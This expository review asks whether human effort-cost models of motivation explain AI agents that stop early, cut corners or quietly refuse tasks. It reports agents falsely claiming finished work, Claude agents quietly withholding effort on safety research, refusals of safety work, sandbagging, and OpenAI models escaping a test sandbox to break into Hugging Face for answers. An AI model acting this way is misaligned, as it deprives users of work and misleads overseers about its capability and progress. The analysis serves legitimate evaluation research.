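# Effort costs and loss of motivation as explanations for AI agents that disengage from tasks

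## AI agents, effort and motivation

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using software tools and reading the results, until it stops or is stopped. People now give agents tasks that take hours or days, and agents often stop with work unfinished and much of their budget unused. (An agent's budget is the time, tool calls or tokens it may use; tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.) Disengagement is the general name for stopping, or doing less than the agent could, while the task is unfinished and budget remains. People and animals also sometimes stop trying at things they are able to do, and psychiatrists and neuroscientists have built mathematical models of this in which the effort a task requires lowers the value of doing it. It is an open question whether those models apply to AI agents or the similarity is only superficial.

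### An agent that stopped early

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents the central research question of a different unpublished machine-learning paper and asked it to write a paper good enough for a top conference. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, further credit for computing hardware, and an AI reviewer that graded drafts as a conference referee would. The agents could check the time and their spending at any moment, and the researchers encouraged them to use whatever remained. One agent declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both runs ended with less than half the model credit spent.

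The draft had a beginning and an end. What the agent left undone was the task, which was a paper that would pass review.

It is hard to say whether the agent was unable or unwilling to continue. Before the researchers extended the original deadline by a day, both agents had filed completion reports that listed what they would do with more time, so they had not run out of things to try. But their reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents mostly answered its criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and the researchers doubt that even several more weeks would have led to a better idea. If they are right, the seven hours were worth little. The researchers think the budget went unspent because agents are poorly calibrated about time. An agent can read and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, which no person can, but it does not seem to take this into account. Such an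 agent might stop even though it is able and willing to continue.

Two runs are a small sample, but early stops are also common in other tests. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) reports that on AutoLab, a set of long tasks for agents, the agent itself ends 65.6% of runs, and half of those stops come before it has used a third of its budget. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act as advocates for patients, and 744 of its 1,053 incomplete runs ended when the agent called the "finish" command with required work still open. But in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), where agents get 90 minutes per task, 518 of 660 unresolved runs ended when time ran out with the agent still working. The time limit may hide early stopping, since it cuts off an agent that would have quit after two hours.

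Agents that stop early often tell the user that they have finished. In *BABA-Bench*, 717 final summaries clearly claimed that the case was complete, but 233 of them (32%) came from runs that had not reached every required outcome. The share is approximate because the reviewers who sorted the summaries agreed only moderately at first. The remedy depends on why the agent stopped. If it could have continued, telling it to continue may be enough. The PostTrainBench leaderboard, which ranks agents on training small language models, carries a note that someone manually told OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up.

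Developers need to know why an agent stops so they can decide what to repair. *BABA-Bench* concludes that its agents fail to finish mainly because they do not find the route to the required outcome, and urging them to continue would not help them find it. The cause matters even more to safety evaluators, who test agents partly to learn whether they can do dangerous things. A low score is reassuring only if the agent applied its full ability. An agent might hold back out of habit, because it objects to the task without admitting it, or to score low on a test deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In each case, the score understates what the agent can do.

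### What an agent consists of

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on a vast amount of human writing, adjusting the weights so that the actual next token gets a higher probability.

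On its own, a language model only produces text. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around it that supplies its tools, manages its context and determines when a run ends. When the model writes a request to open a file or run a program, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. In many harnesses, the run ends when the model writes a message that contains no such request, so a single message can end a task early. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent, running on the model qwen3.7-max, that ended a research task after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis and closed with "Ready for your next instruction." That would be an ordinary place to pause in a chat, but here it ended the run with a score of zero.

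A different harness would have treated the same message as a pause. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using a harness that restarted the agent with a new review of its paper whenever it stopped with budget left. This agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and its paper had many of the same faults. Because the model and the harness both changed, we can't tell which of them raised the spending, but the result does show that an agent can use up its budget and still do poor work.

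The context window is the amount of text that a model can read at once, and a run of several days overflows it many times. Harnesses handle this by compaction, which replaces older text with a summary. The agent loses whatever the summary leaves out unless it saved the material in a file. Kirgis and colleagues saw agents acknowledge rules about how long to explore and later ignore them, and they suspect compaction. An agent that has lost the instruction to use its remaining budget will break it even if it isn't reluctant to work. Lost context probably doesn't explain all the failures, though, because two runs failed in the same ways even though a software fault forced the harness to reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times.

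After the first round of training, developers usually apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. The method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning can shape when an agent stops as well as how it works. If a grader gave full marks to incomplete work, the model would develop a habit of handing in incomplete work. The weights normally stay fixed once the model is in use, so an agent at work receives no reward in this sense and has only the habits it learned from past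 rewards.

### How long a task agents can complete

The usual yardstick comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks, runs each agent six times on every task, and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

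$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% horizon. When $t = h$ the exponent is zero and the agent has an even chance.

METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a looser figure of about a working week and notes that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. This affects the horizon more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found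 that accounting for uncertainty in human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The scale is also uneven, because difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026). Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

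Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but they can also run for six days and fail, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for 27 hours. The figure also does not apply to work that software cannot check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help.

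The curve takes in only successes and failures, so a run that the agent abandons lowers it as much as one in which the agent tries fully and fails. Yet the horizon is often read as a measure of capability, meaning what an agent can achieve when it fully applies its abilities. METR guards against some failures unrelated to capability by choosing a suitable harness for each model and checking that the token budget was large enough. Even so, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent running on OpenAI's older GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The agent evidently could do the tasks with mixed results at least some of the time, so its failures on them need an explanation other than inability.

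### Motivation as something to measure

Computational psychiatry studies mental disorders with mathematical models of how people choose and learn. *Computational fingerprinting* (Pessiglione, 2021) explains why the field wanted such models for motivation. Clinicians usually use questionnaires to assess apathy, a loss of self-started, goal-directed behaviour that inability does not explain. One widely used scale includes the question "Do you have motivation?" The answer depends on the patient's insight into their own state and willingness to admit something unflattering, and it does not show what has gone wrong. Asking an AI agent why it stopped has much the same weaknesses.

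The alternative is to watch what people do. In a typical test, a patient squeezes a handgrip for money. Harder squeezes earn more, and the stake changes from trial to trial. A model of choice predicts how hard the patient will squeeze at each stake, using parameters for sensitivity to reward, effort and fatigue. Researchers adjust these parameters until the predicted squeezes match the real ones as closely as possible, then compare patients' parameters with other people's. Two patients who both squeeze weakly can have different parameters. One may respond little to higher stakes, while the other may respond to them normally but be unusually sensitive to effort.

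In the handgrip test, the experimenter first measures each patient's maximal force and then expresses every squeeze as a share of it, which separates weakness from unwillingness. Even this relies on the patient trying hard once. The method is difficult to copy for an AI agent on an open-ended research task because nobody has a comparable maximum, and any attempt to measure one depends on whether the agent tries hard, which is what is in doubt.

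Pessiglione defines motivation as a function that activates behaviour and directs it toward goals, and measures it by the largest cost someone would accept to reach the goal. Because this definition concerns what motivation does, a version of it can apply to a machine. For an agent, motivation is whatever determines how much of its ability it applies to a task. Motivation in this sense doesn't imply feelings, and may be something as mundane as a habit from training, a line in the prompt or a setting. In trial runs by Kirgis and colleagues, agents with step-by-step reasoning switched off returned papers within a few days, well before the deadline, while agents with reasoning set high worked until much closer to it. In the functional sense, that setting changed the agents' motivation, though it probably changed their capability too.

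### Describing, predicting and naming a cause

Someone who applies a psychiatric model to an agent might be claiming that the model describes the agent's behaviour, predicts it, or identifies its cause. Each claim needs different evidence. The same is true in psychiatry. Pessiglione hopes that fitted parameters will explain a patient's apathy, point to a fault in the brain and predict which drug will help, but he calls his links between the model's quantities and particular brain regions speculation at this stage.

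If an agent abandons long tasks more often than short ones over several hundred runs, a model with an effort cost will fit the data. It is an acceptable description because it summarises those runs in a few numbers. To be predictive, the model must also use parameters fitted to those runs to forecast when the agent will stop on new tasks or after a change in the budget, and do so better than a simple rule such as "it stops once it has handed something in". A causal claim requires that something in the agent affects stopping as the cost does in the equation, so that changing it changes when the agent stops.

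A model can pass the first two tests and fail the last. For example, training might leave an agent with a habit of stopping after about fifty tool calls, however the work is going. The agent would then leave long tasks unfinished more often than short ones. An effort-cost model would describe this pattern well and keep predicting it as long as new tasks resembled the old ones, even though the agent was not weighing effort against anything. An experimenter could check by making each call more laborious while keeping the number of calls the same. An agent responding to effort should stop sooner, while one following the habit would still stop at about fifty calls.

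## Stopping early, cutting corners and quiet refusal

Experimenters have to decide which runs count as stopping before they can test whether effort or habit made an agent stop. Agents do too little in several ways that need different evidence and probably different fixes, so fitting one model of motivation to all of them at once mixes different behaviors together.

### Three forms of disengagement

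Early stopping means ending a run while the task is incomplete and budget remains. An evaluator can usually identify it from the log, which shows who ended the run, what was left to do and how much budget remained. An early stop is disengagement only if the agent could have done the rest of the task, which the log does not show.

An agent cuts corners when it skips a required part of the task, or substitutes something easier, although it had the ability and budget to do that part properly. The agent may appear active until the end of the run, so an evaluator has to compare the work with the instructions to find the gap. Some agents admit the shortcut and others conceal it. Evaluators should record concealment separately from corner-cutting, because an agent can also falsely report work that it could not have done.

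Quiet refusal means withholding effort because of an objection to the task, without telling the person who set it. An agent counts as objecting if it holds back because of what the task is about and would work normally on an equally hard task with different content, whether or not it has feelings about the task. It may act on the objection by stopping early or cutting corners, so quiet refusal overlaps with both. Unless the agent wrote the objection down, its log may look just like that of an agent without one.

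Agents also leave tasks undone without disengaging. In an open refusal, the agent says that it will not do the work, and the person who set the task can argue, rephrase it or find someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused safety research in this way, calling it inappropriate or concerning. Anthropic noticed that the later Opus 4.8 tended to over-elaborate its refusals, which is the opposite of refusing quietly. In an honest failure, the agent tries, fails and says so. When the budget runs out, the harness ends the run regardless of what the agent would have done next.

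Breakdowns are easier to mistake for disengagement, because the agent does abandon its task. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending-machine business. One agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assumed that stock had arrived before it had, decided that the business had failed and tried to close it. When the simulation kept charging a daily fee of $2, the agent tried to report the charges to the FBI as a crime. It was still working hard, but on the wrong problem, because it had lost track of its situation. That model is long out of date, but the case is a good reason to read the end of a log before classifying an abandoned task as an early stop.

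### Early stops on long business tasks

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured how early stopping changes as tasks get longer. The researchers generated 1,050 tasks in seven simulated businesses. The tasks included reconciling accounts, arranging journeys and baggage, and publishing sets of interdependent documents. A rule-based program first solved every task with the same tools the agents would have, which showed that each was possible. The researchers measured each task's workload by the amount of text in the program's tool calls and their results, then sorted the tasks into five bands, from 64K (up to about 65,000 tokens) to 1M (up to about a million).

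The program's solution also set the budget. Each agent could make

$$B = R + \lceil 0.5A \rceil$$

tool calls, where $R$ is the number the program used and $A$ is how many of those carried out business operations. This was usually ample. For each of the five models, the median successful run used only 8% to 12% more calls than the program had.

An agent was unlikely to stop by accident. It was told that a final answer would end the whole task and was not a progress update. When it submitted one, the harness required it to confirm by submitting again. This rules out most stops like the one after four turns in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, where the agent seemed only to be waiting for its next instruction.

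Each model attempted every task, for a total of 5,250 runs, of which 2,826 failed. The tool allowance ran out in only 169 of the failures. In 2,558, the agent submitted a final answer that did not pass. On average, agents met 90.4% of a task's individual goals in the smallest band and 46.8% in the largest. Liu and colleagues counted the most extreme early stops, in which the agent had met less than a quarter of the goals and had more than half of its tool allowance left. The last two columns give the same share for two of the models.

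| Workload | Failed final answers measured | Extreme early stops | Share, all models | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 206 | 5 | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 128K | 406 | 21 | 5.2% | 15.9% | 1.6% |
| 256K | 518 | 79 | 15.3% | 36.6% | 3.0% |
| 512K | 609 | 191 | 31.4% | 67.3% | 16.0% |
| 1M | 706 | 381 | 54.0% | 83.0% | 48.1% |

These figures are shares of failed final answers. As a share of all runs in a band, extreme early stops rose from 0.5% to 36.3%. Changing the cut-off makes little difference. If the agent must have 40% of its allowance left instead of half, extreme early stops make up 58.9% of failed final answers in the largest band. With 60%, they make up 47.5%.

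Some of this rise could occur without agents becoming more inclined to stop. An agent that always did the same amount of work would complete a smaller share of a longer task and use a smaller share of its allowance. The logistics tasks allow a rough check because the number of bookings in each is known. Gemini 3.8 Flash met 96.7% of its goals in the smallest tasks, which have 16 bookings each, so it completed about 15. In the largest tasks, which have 224 to 320 bookings, it met 0.4%, or about one. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 12 bookings in the smallest tasks and somewhere between 32 and 46 in the largest. So neither model did a fixed amount of work, since GPT completed more bookings in the largest tasks, though not nearly enough to finish them, and Gemini completed fewer.

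Gemini's pattern is roughly what we would expect from an effort cost if the agent weighed the whole job before starting, or from a very large task overwhelming the agent's planning. The booking count may understate what Gemini did, because a booking counts only once the simulation accepts it as part of the whole network. But in its failed final answers at the largest workload, Gemini left a median of 96.1% of its allowance unused, so it cannot have done very much.

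In one extreme case of early stopping, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a final answer after finishing 11 of the 81 pages it had to publish and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted calls. When asked whether it was sure, it submitted again without using another tool. The harness had not yet compacted its context, so compaction could not have removed its instructions. At the same rate, all 81 pages would have taken roughly 1,270 calls, well within the allowance, although later pages can be harder because they draw on earlier ones. Grok 4.6 met every goal in this type of task at every workload.

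Agents also gave up on individual goals. When work on a goal failed a check, the agent could correct it and try again. In the largest band, about 25% of the goals that failed a check never passed and got fewer than seven further checks, while 2.3% failed seven further checks. In the smallest band, the figures were 10.4% and 1.7%. So for most goals that never passed, the agent had stopped retrying or the run had ended before it could retry. Nobody knows how many would have passed on another attempt.

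The same data show how easy it is to misidentify the cause of early stopping. Runs in which the harness had compacted the context at least once met 71.3% of their goals, compared with 37.0% for runs without compaction. Compaction loses detail, so it probably didn't improve results that much. As Liu and colleagues point out, an agent that stops early never reaches the point where compaction begins, so the comparison mostly separates long runs from short ones.

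### Changing the harness or supplying a plan

On 50 finance tasks, ten from each band, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 9 times under the original harness and 42 times when Liu and colleagues moved it to Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. Failed final answers fell from 38 to 8. The weights were the same, so its frequent failures under the original harness were not caused by a fixed trait of the model. The two set-ups differed in how the agent called its tools, how its requests reached the model and how the harness managed context, and the experiment does not show which difference mattered.

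The finance results are weak evidence that a better harness cures early stopping. In the main experiment, GPT met 85.8% of its goals on even the largest finance tasks but passed none of them, because each task also had requirements for the release as a whole. Most of the 38 failed answers were therefore probably nearly finished work with a fault in it. The document tasks, where the agent quit after 11 pages, would better test whether Codex prevents early stopping, but the comparison did not include them.

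In *BABA-Bench*, the patient-advocacy test, agents ended 71% of their incomplete runs themselves, while 21% reached the limit of 150 actions. They had nearly always started the task, since only 3% of the runs they ended early contained no operations. Models differed greatly. Gemini 3.7 Flash used about 46 actions per case and never reached the limit in an incomplete run, while a model called Inkling used all 150 in more than half of its runs.

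The researchers then gave two models a sequence of steps known to work for each case. The share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Both models could evidently carry out the steps, which suggests that they had stopped because they did not know what to do next.

That reading is probably right for many of the runs, but a route both supplies a plan that the agent may have been unable to find and spares it the work of looking for one. An agent that could have found the route with another forty phone calls, but didn't make them, would improve just as much as one that couldn't have found it. When the researchers lowered the reasoning setting instead, the same success rates fell to 10.6% and 17.0%. That drop fits both explanations, because less thinking would make the results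 worse whether the agents had lacked ability or had stopped searching too soon.

### Cutting corners

Some of the work that agents skip is easy. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, reports a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 80 files and told it to go through each one, flag the problems and fix what it could. The agent supplied a full report saying that all 80 were done, but it had opened only 11. The account is third-hand and comes without a log. Still, because the agent could open 11 files, inability is an unlikely explanation for skipping the rest unless something interrupted the run.

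*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) gives a much longer account, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research who worked with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks with loose specifications, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then said it had finished. Its closing message often listed everything it had done, sometimes with tick marks, and left out or played down what was missing.

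In one case the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to an asynchronous style, in which the program can do other work while it waits. The researcher also asked it to let users interrupt the program at certain points. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. It added none of the interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests passed because they tested unchanged code. In its summary, the agent called this an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When the researcher asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

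As in that last answer, when asked whether it had completed all of its instructions, the agent usually said at once that it hadn't. So the model could access this information, at least when questioned, and ignorance doesn't easily explain why the summary left it out. But the agent may not have been knowingly withholding it, because a model can recognise a gap when someone points it out without having checked for gaps beforehand.

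The parts of a task that agents skip can suggest why they skip them. According to Redwood Research, agents tended to skip parts that were harder, that they were likelier to get wrong and that software could not easily check. The researcher guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks had rewarded leaving out anything that might fail visibly. If so, agents are avoiding exposure to failure and should get through a long, safe chore without trouble. If an effort cost were the cause, that chore would be among the first things they skipped. Most of the observations fit both explanations, because harder parts of a task tend to be both riskier and more laborious. Russell's story fits an effort cost better, since reading 80 files is safe and tedious, but it is a single anecdote.

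The researcher tried several remedies on Opus 4.5. Telling the agent to be thorough and resist its bias toward stopping often failed. An exit checklist helped somewhat, and a second agent that reviewed the work helped more, although the first agent sometimes responded to the reviewer by citing time constraints that did not exist. When given a budget, the first agent used it as another excuse to finish early. Eventually the researcher had the harness block every exit until the agent wrote a set sentence declaring the task complete and the checklist done, but the agent sometimes wrote the sentence when it wasn't true. Opus 4.6 left less work undone, but a strict checklist made it spend a long time on unproductive checks.

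These observations are one researcher's experience, without counts, from unusually hard tasks that agents often carried out alone. The researcher says that for many of the examples it is unclear whether the fault lay in the agent's aims or its abilities, and in spring 2026 expected that this exact behaviour would probably become much less common within a year. *BABA-Bench* has counts for one part of it. When a final summary clearly claimed that a case was complete, the claim was true 88% of the time for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 30% of the time for the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5. Better models seem to report more accurately, though about one in eight of these claims was false even in the best result.

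Newer models do not always improve on older ones, either. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports two tests in which its new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. An agent in that position has not necessarily cut corners, since the missing file may have made the work impossible, but leaving out the obstacle is misleading. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions, so the models could mention the obstacles when prompted.

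People often use "laziness" for any shortcut, including reward hacking, which is earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio tells Nolan that laziness is a side effect of misalignment in which models take the path of least resistance. But some shortcuts take a lot of work. In 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find the test answers. This cheating took sustained effort toward a goal nobody had given them. An agent like that needs restraint, and encouraging it to try harder could make things worse.

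Rule-breaking in *BABA-Bench* does not look like an attempt to save effort either. Among runs that reached every required outcome, those that broke a rule took 80 steps on average, and those that kept to the rules took 56. Longer runs offer more chances to break a rule, which may explain some of the gap. But when the same model handled the same case once breaking a rule and once keeping to the rules, the rule-breaking run was shorter in only a third of the 75 pairs. The agents also did not break rules mainly when they were running out of actions, since the first missing permission in a typical run came 42% of the way through.

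### Quiet refusal

The clearest known case of quiet refusal happened inside Anthropic. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) reviews the company's account, which covers events up to July 2026. In a controlled safety experiment, agents running on Claude had to find new kinds of training data that would make a model misbehave. They were willing to improve existing methods but not to invent new ones. After one agent dropped the original aim and went back to refining older techniques, later agents that used the same shared notebook did so too.

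No one noticed for three days, until someone thought progress was slower than it should have been and read the notebook. The automated scores had kept moving normally, presumably because refining an old method also produces results that a program can score. The problem was probably harder to spot because it had spread from agent to agent. If only one agent had held back, its results would have stood out against the others.

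These agents worked for three days on the part of the job that they would do, so a general shortage of effort does not explain their behaviour. But inventing a method is harder and less certain than improving one, so the work they objected to was also the work that an effort cost would discourage most. Without the notebook, an evaluator who had only the scores and the finished work could not have told an objection from a preference for the easier job. The evaluator would have had to give the agents an equally difficult invention task with harmless content to separate the two.

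Anthropic calls the episode "partial refusals on safety work" and finds it troubling. thezvi is less sure that the model was at fault, because the work had obvious dangerous uses and an agent that cannot verify why someone wants it has some reason to decline. On this view, the problem was the process and perhaps a lack of trust, and if Claude is going to refuse, it needs to be free to refuse openly. That seems right, but a reasonable objection still does damage when it stays hidden, since researchers who don't know about it will take three days of half-hearted results as evidence that the idea doesn't work.

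Agents in groups can also put in less effort without any objection. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) studied software and consulting tasks and found that teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. There is no reason to think that a safety lead would have settled the objection in Anthropic's experiment, since the new lead might have shared it.

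An agent that sandbags deliberately underperforms on a test to influence what people do or believe, for instance to get itself released by looking harmless. An agent that quietly refuses holds back because of the task itself, and would do so even if nobody were scoring it. Writers on AI safety often use "sandbagging" more broadly, to mean secretly holding back for any reason. Anthropic's list of ways a misaligned model could contribute to catastrophe includes sandbagging on safety research, and thezvi counts the notebook incident as sandbagging in this broader sense.

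The narrower meaning of sandbagging is useful because deliberate underperformance and reduced effort leave different traces. To underperform deliberately, an agent has to recognise the test, decide on a score and make its mistakes look natural, and current models usually do this planning in written reasoning that a monitor can read. An agent that just tries less hard has nothing to plan. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that conscious sandbagging would probably be detected over time, but doubts that this holds for "sandbagging mediated by lack of motivation", and thinks some of this kind already exists. It isn't strictly deliberate, so it falls outside the narrow definition, and a safety evaluator who looked only for scheming would miss it.

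### Borderline cases

Redwood Research describes Opus 4.5 often finishing just before its context window fills up, and suggests that the model may have learned to wrap up before compaction, which can go badly in a poor harness. If the harness can compact the context and carry on, the agent still has budget left and has stopped early. If it can't, the context window is part of the budget and the agent has run out. The agent could behave identically in both cases, since it may not know which harness it is in. If an agent stops because it mistakes a full context window for the end of its budget, telling it that the run will continue may be enough to fix this.

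In *BABA-Bench*, Claude Opus 5 was helping a patient get a mobility scooter, and one field on a consent form required the advocate to confirm that the patient had reviewed when the authorisation would end and how to revoke it. The agent ticked the box without asking the patient. By the definition this is cutting corners, because asking would have taken one action and the agent had plenty left. But it went on to take at least thirty more steps on the case, and all 16 runs that reached the required outcomes made the same false statement. Agents trying to save effort would probably not all have skipped the same step. More likely they treated the field as a formality, so clarifying the form might help more than motivating the agent.

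Nolan recalls OpenAI acknowledging in 2025 that Codex sometimes claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, in one example a request to modify code that did not exist. This false report resembles the one about the 80 files, but here the agent had left out nothing it was able to do, so it had neither stopped early in the sense that matters for motivation nor cut a corner. An evaluator who sorted runs by their false reports would group the two cases together, although more effort would have helped only with the 80 files.

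## How the cost of effort lowers the value of a task

The idea that an agent might stop because the remaining work takes too much effort comes from experiments on people. An effort cost is how much the work a task requires lowers the task's value to whoever is deciding whether to do it. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they infer it from which offers of pay for effort people accept.

### A standard effort task

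Derosiere, Vassiliadis and colleagues (2025), in *Fronto-motor circuits linked to effort-based decision-making and apathy in healthy subjects*, paid 45 healthy adults to tense the right biceps. They began by measuring each person's maximum. The participant pulled against a fixed handle as hard as possible for five seconds, three times, while the experimenters gave encouragement, and the best attempt counted. After some practice, each trial went like this:

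1. The screen showed a required force (20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the participant's maximum) and a payment (1, 5, 10 or 20 euro cents).
2. The participant had five seconds to accept or refuse by pressing a key with the left hand.
3. After accepting, the participant had to hold the required force for at least 2.7 of the next 4 seconds. Success earned the payment and failure earned nothing.
4. After a refusal, the next offer came two seconds later.

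Each of the 16 combinations of force and payment came up ten times. Participants accepted fewer offers as the force rose and more as the payment rose. A reward's subjective value falls as the effort needed to get it rises, an effect called effort discounting.

In this design a refusal also saved at least five seconds, so some people may have refused to finish sooner. Every offer took the same time, so this can't explain why they refused the heavier offers more often, but it could have made them more likely to refuse any offer. Mehrhof and Nord (2025), in *A common alteration in effort-based decision-making*, avoided the problem in an online version where people clicked a mouse quickly to win points. Anyone who refused had to wait as long as the clicking would have taken, and received one point.

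### Why effort is relative to each person's maximum

Like Pessiglione's handgrip test, this task scales the required effort to each person's maximum, so that weaker participants aren't mistaken for unwilling ones. Valton, Mkrtchian and colleagues (2025), in *A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression*, point out that most earlier studies of depression did not do this, which made the hard task easier for some participants than for others.

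It also helps if people nearly always succeed at the challenges they accept, because otherwise they might refuse for fear of failing. Mehrhof and Nord's participants completed 98.7% of the challenges they accepted.

Participants who hold back while the experimenter measures their maximum force get easier targets, which makes them look more willing to exert effort than they are. Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2021), in *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice*, tried to prevent this by showing participants a line at 105% and then 110% of their previous best and urging them to reach it. Derosiere and colleagues measured the maximum again after every block of trials to adjust the targets for muscle fatigue, but did not tell participants that the targets would change. Participants who knew could have pulled weakly during these measurements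 to make the rest of the session easier.

### The shape of the cost

The simplest assumption is that each extra unit of effort lowers the value of an offer by the same amount. If $R$ is the reward, $E$ the effort and $k$ the strength of a person's discounting, the linear function is

$$V = R - kE$$

The parabolic function makes extra effort cost more when the task is already hard:

$$V = R - kE^2$$

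Under this function, going from 60% to 80% of maximal force costs 2.3 times as much as going from 20% to 40%. A sigmoidal function also starts gently and steepens, but flattens out again at high effort:

$$V = R\left[1-\left(\frac{1}{1+\exp(-k(E-p))}-\frac{1}{1+\exp(kp)}\right)\bigl(1+\exp(-kp)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $p$ sets the point where the curve stops steepening, and $k$ sets how sharply it drops. The other terms make the value equal $R$ at zero effort and approach zero when effort is very high.

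The best evidence for the sigmoidal function comes from Klein-Flügge, Kennerley and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioral Modeling of Human Choices Reveals Dissociable Effects*. They asked 23 people to choose between pairs of offers that differed in payment and in the force of a 12-second grip. The sigmoidal function predicted 84.0% of these choices, and the hyperbolic function ($V = R/(1+kE)$) predicted 76.6%. In another session, the same people chose between payments that would arrive after delays of up to 75 weeks. The hyperbolic function, with delay in place of effort, described these choices best. In that function, the first few weeks of waiting matter most. Researchers had often assumed that people discount effort hyperbolically too.

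In a second experiment, the researchers measured how effort reduces the value of a payment without assuming the shape of the curve. For each of six grip levels, they adjusted the payment until the participant was indifferent between gripping for it and taking a smaller sum for no effort. Low effort reduced the payment's value slightly, and higher effort reduced it progressively more.

This is good evidence that the cost steepens, but weak evidence for the sigmoidal function, because the parabolic function also fitted the choices well. The two differ most near the limit of a person's strength, where the parabola keeps falling and the sigmoid flattens. Klein-Flügge and colleagues find the flattening plausible, since efforts beyond a person's strength are all similarly impossible, but they say that this still needs testing.

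The parabolic function has done best in other studies that didn't test the sigmoidal one. Derosiere and colleagues found that it did better than linear and exponential functions. Mehrhof and Nord found the same with 958 people, but their effort levels weren't evenly spaced. The easiest level was clicking at 30% of top speed for 8 seconds, and the hardest was 90% for 17 seconds. For someone of average speed, the four levels took about 15, 33, 59 and 93 clicks. Even if a participant disliked every click equally, their effort cost would seem to rise more steeply with each level. Derosiere and colleagues' smaller study avoids this problem because its force levels were evenly spaced and all lasted the same time.

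Some results at least partly favour a linear cost. Valton and colleagues compared 70 models of choices about squeezing a handgrip, and the best one included both a linear and a quadratic effort term. In *Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment* (2025), the simplest model, which had a linear cost, did best. *Physical and cognitive effort discounting across different reward magnitudes* (2017) found that the best model was a power function, whose curvature can vary. It also noted that published results disagree widely.

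Researchers also disagree about whether effort takes a fixed amount off a reward or a fixed share of it. The linear and parabolic functions above subtract an amount. The sigmoidal function removes a share, as does the version of the linear function in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying subjective valuation of effort costs* (2017), which is $V = R(1-kE)$. The 2017 study of reward magnitudes found that people became less sensitive to effort as the reward grew. Subtraction would produce this, since a cost of 2 takes half of a reward of 4 but only a tenth of a reward of 20. *Worth the work?* (Burrell, Pastor-Bernier and Schultz, 2023) also supports subtraction. It estimated the value of rewards and the cost of effort separately for two monkeys, and subtracting the cost from the value predicted new choices better than parabolic or exponential discounting did.

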